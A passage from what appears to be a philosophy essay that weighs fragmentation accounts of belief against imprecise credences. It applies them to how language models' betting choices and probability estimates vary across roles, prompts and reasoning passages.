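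This model can also reject both of Elga's bets without imprecise credences. Bet A has an expected value of −$1.25 under the credence it uses as a forecaster, and Bet B has the same expected value under the credence it uses as an adviser. Each rejection therefore maximizes expected value under the credence in use at the time.

To test whether the roles cause the inconsistency, the experimenter can fix the role and repeat the offers, changing only details that shouldn't matter. If the role determines the belief, the choices within each role should fit one credence, apart from a few errors near the break-even price. If the model has a band of credences instead, it should waver or refuse at the middle prices in both roles. Some inconsistency will probably remain even with the role fixed, since Chawla and colleagues found intransitive choices when the prompt and the order of the options didn't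 change.

Stable choices don't prove the roles have different credences, because an adviser may just be more cautious with other people's money. Tickets on not-R can separate the two explanations. If the adviser's credence in R is 0.35, it should pay up to $0.65 for a ticket on not-R. If it will pay only about $0.35 for a ticket on either R or not-R, the role has made it more cautious or given it a band of credences.

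The two readings can also be compared by giving the model new evidence. Egan notes that evidence often reaches some fragments and not others, as when someone knows that the power is out but goes upstairs to use the computer. Suppose the model receives evidence that is nine times as likely if R is true. If both fragments update on it, their credences rise to about 0.94 and 0.83, and the two roles then disagree only at $0.85. If the adviser sees the same evidence but still acts on 0.35, the fragmentation reading can accommodate that, but a representor that updates in the standard way cannot.

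### One fragment for every question

Fragmentation can become as uninformative as the vacuous set. If every question counts as its own context, a fragment that is certain of R can explain each purchase, and a fragment that is certain of not-R can explain each decline. Similarly, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's theory would explain any choices if it used a separate ranking for each menu.

The restrictions disappear quickly. Suppose the interpreter divides the ten prices into groups of neighboring prices before seeing any choices, and allows each group its own credence.

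| Number of contexts | Prices in each | Patterns allowed | Share of all 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 36 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 243 | 23.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 100% |

These figures assume that the interpreter fixes the groups in advance. An interpreter who can decide after each choice which context the model was in needs only two fragments, one that always buys and one that never does, to explain any series of choices. Limiting the number of fragments therefore doesn't by itself stop the interpreter from explaining away inconsistent behavior.

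Language models make it especially easy to draw contexts too narrowly. At temperature zero, the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer, so an interpreter who treats each exact prompt as a separate context will find stable choices in almost every context. Passing the fixed-context test is informative only if each context covers many different prompts.

Egan also warns that if we can vary the belief behind each piece of behavior as finely as we like, we can "explain" any pattern. But there should be something an agent could do that would rule out interpreting its behavior as guided by beliefs. Egan calls the question of how to constrain these variations open and urgent.

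### Norby's objection

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* (2014) that the problem remains however finely we divide the contexts. Fragmentation seems to offer a law that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But a fragment being active just means that it guides your behavior, so the law reduces to the claim that you act as if something is true when you are disposed to act as if it is true.

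A weaker law would be that you act on each of your beliefs in some circumstances. Norby replies that this law doesn't distinguish believing something from going along with it for the sake of conversation. If someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat, you may talk as if the tooth were gold even though you know it isn't.

Defenders could instead specify the conditions under which people use each belief. Psychologists have discovered some of these conditions. For example, someone who can't recall the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". But Norby argues that the conditions alone would then predict what people do, and the fragments would add nothing. Norby also doubts that fragments match real divisions in memory, because a cue can bring back one memory but not another even when the same memory system stores both.

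Elga and Rayo don't need fragments to match parts of the mind, because an access table describes only what information an agent can use. Two creatures with very different minds could share one. In response to the worry about triviality, they propose dividing contexts finely enough to account for as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarsely enough to give a reasonably systematic description of them. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify exactly how finely to divide the contexts, and an interpreter who divides them after seeing the agent's choices can still tailor them to fit those choices.

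The ticket example suggests a better answer to the objection that fragments add nothing. If we know only that the role matters, we can predict when the model's choices will change, but not what it will choose. A list of its choices would need 20 entries, one for each price in each role. Two credences can replace that list, and they also let us predict how the model will respond to tickets on not-R and to Elga's bets. If the model's choices about R as an adviser implied nothing about its other choices in that role, Norby would be right that the fragment adds nothing.

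Norby's point about going along with things is harder to answer for language models, because prompts often ask them to play a part. A model told to be a pessimistic adviser may act as if the probability of R were 0.35, much as an actor would. Its choices in that role might be perfectly predictable without showing what, if anything, it believes about R.

### Naming the contexts in advance

The best way to avoid an empty explanation is to name the contexts before collecting the choices and predict which belief each will trigger. An experimenter could write down a rule that sorts prompts into forecasting and advising, then use half of the prices to estimate a credence for each role. The experimenter would then use those credences to predict choices at the remaining prices, for tickets on not-R, and in new prompts for the same roles written by someone who hasn't seen the results.

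In the example, two credences tied to the right roles predict every choice, so their average squared penalty is zero. Without knowing the role, the best prediction is a 50 percent chance of buying at each of the four middle prices, which gives an average penalty of 0.100. The band 0.35 to 0.65 with a coin toss makes the same prediction. A single credence of 0.5 with no allowance for error does worse, at 0.200. To check that the roles explain the improvement, the experimenter could shuffle the role labels and fit the two credences again. If they still predicted held-out choices better than one credence did, something other than the roles would be responsible.

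Real results could easily fall between the two readings. The model might waver between $0.55 and $0.75 as a forecaster, and between $0.25 and $0.45 as an adviser. Elga and Rayo's framework allows for this, because they favor putting a set of probability functions in each row of an access table. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) instead gives each choice condition a single credence function, which the agent uses to maximize expected utility. The version with sets is more flexible, but it lets an interpreter explain away an odd choice by either widening a band or adding a context. Each change would need to improve predictions by itself.

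### A separate set for every scenario

Mahtani's *The Dispositional Account of Credence* takes the recording of choices almost to its limit. It starts from de Finetti's test, in which you name a betting rate for a proposition before you learn which side of the bet you will have to take. You would name 0.5 every time for a fair coin landing heads. But if the proposition is that your neighbor has a tin of sardines in her cupboard, you might name 0.4 on one occasion and 0.6 on another, with the same evidence and no good reason for the difference.

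Mahtani represents your state of belief with a set of sets. Each inner set corresponds to one scenario in which you might take the test, and contains every credence function that fits the numbers you would name there. You may name different numbers in two scenarios even when no difference between the scenarios explains why, unlike in Lewis's two situations in Princeton. The account therefore describes the unstable betting that Mahtani associates with imprecise credences, rather than beliefs triggered by recognizable contexts.

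Some of the functions break the probability axioms. If you name 0.4 for sardines and 0.5 for no sardines in the same scenario, no probability function fits both answers, but Mahtani can still represent them with functions whose values for the two don't sum to 1. You count as rational only if every inner set contains at least one probability function. Your answers in different scenarios need not agree.

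Mahtani uses this extra freedom to handle Roger White's painted coin in a new way. The coin has just landed with the side marked X facing up, so you now know that it landed heads if and only if X is true. Mahtani thinks you could reasonably name 0.5 whenever someone asks about heads, and almost any number when someone asks only about X. If someone asks about both together, you make your answers match by naming 0.5 for each. A set of sets can record all of this. In a single representor, the band for heads would dilate to match the band for X, so it would not show that you always bet on heads at 0.5.

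Mahtani argues that the account is simpler than the standard one, despite its extra layer of sets, because the choices that determine an agent's state of belief appear directly in the model of that state. But recording those choices accurately doesn't necessarily explain them. If a language model names 0.65 in one conversation and 0.35 in another, the interpreter enters both, and could have entered any other numbers just as easily. The interpreter can't use those entries to predict what the language model will name in a scenario they haven't observed.

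Mahtani acknowledges a circularity in the dispositional account, since the agent's choices determine the sets, and the sets then determine which choices are permissible. Mahtani replies that ordinary imprecise credences have the same problem if choices determine the representor, and that the dispositional account only makes it more obvious. That is a fair defense of the dispositional account against its rival, and Mahtani doesn't offer the account as a way of reducing credences to something else. But because both theories have the problem, an interpreter has to add a restriction to either one before it can explain anything.

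The rationality requirement could supply a testable prediction. Suppose an experimenter tells a language model at the start of a conversation that it will have to name rates for both R and not-R. If the model is rational in Mahtani's sense, the two rates should sum to 1, even if its rate for R changes from one conversation to the next. But a failure would refute only the claim that the model is rational, because the set of sets would still represent the model.

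### Sixteen questions about each case

The strongest experiments on language models vary the task and framing rather than the persona. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each patient, Werewolf game or social science study. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. The researchers estimated one hidden credence for each case from the three probability answers and used it to predict the decisions. They then estimated the credence from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers.

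They also allowed two hidden numbers for each case. The second number should have helped if a model used one belief to estimate probabilities and another to make decisions, but it made almost no difference for any of the nine models.

That is good evidence against some kinds of fragmentation, but the test would miss the forecaster and the adviser. The researchers fitted a separate threshold for each question, so a credence that was lower in one task by a regular amount could look like a different threshold. The test can detect separate beliefs only if they rank the cases differently. Comparing the fitted thresholds with those in the prompts partly addresses this problem. The most capable of three models examined in detail stayed closest to its instructions, while weaker models often required a higher credence before acting if the decision was framed as a bet. This might reflect a separate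 belief for betting, but Smolin and Wilder point out that it could also reflect risk aversion.

In another experiment, the researchers treated the model's own reasoning as a context. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate passages of reasoning about how likely the event was, for 30 cases in each domain. The researchers sampled five probability estimates from each passage, or 750 per model in each domain. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case depended on which passage came before them.

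At that rate, holding the passage constant would reduce the standard deviation of the estimates by about 30 percent. A band inferred from answers pooled across passages would therefore be too wide, but much of the variation would remain even within a single passage. When the researchers asked all 16 questions after each passage, answers predicted one another better, sometimes much better, if they followed the same passage. Answers that followed different passages were usually still useful for prediction.

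An interpreter could count each passage the model writes as a context, but nobody can identify that context before the passage is written. The result therefore fits a belief that forms during the conversation better than a stored fragment that a cue activates. It also fits a single credence that varies randomly between conversations.

A test of fragmentation has to compare the effect of changing the prompt with the effect of repeating it. Yamin and colleagues made this comparison when they told models how their estimates would be scored. Only Llama 4 Scout's answers varied much more when the prompt changed than when it was repeated. The new prompt may have triggered a different belief, or the model may have reported the same belief differently.

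The same study tested whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. A patient's chance of having a disease should equal the average of the chances for patients with and without another attribute, weighted by how likely the attribute is. The models were typically much less consistent than a program trained on the true frequencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against the same law of probability and found that the most consistent was about 4.5 times as consistent as the least. Persistent failures were limited to particular items and tended to accompany wrong answers.

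If the form of the question triggered a separate belief, we would expect similar failures across many items. Failures confined to particular items look more like mistakes about those items. An interpreter could still assign the model a separate fragment for each question about each of those items, but allowing one fragment per question would make the account fit any set of answers.
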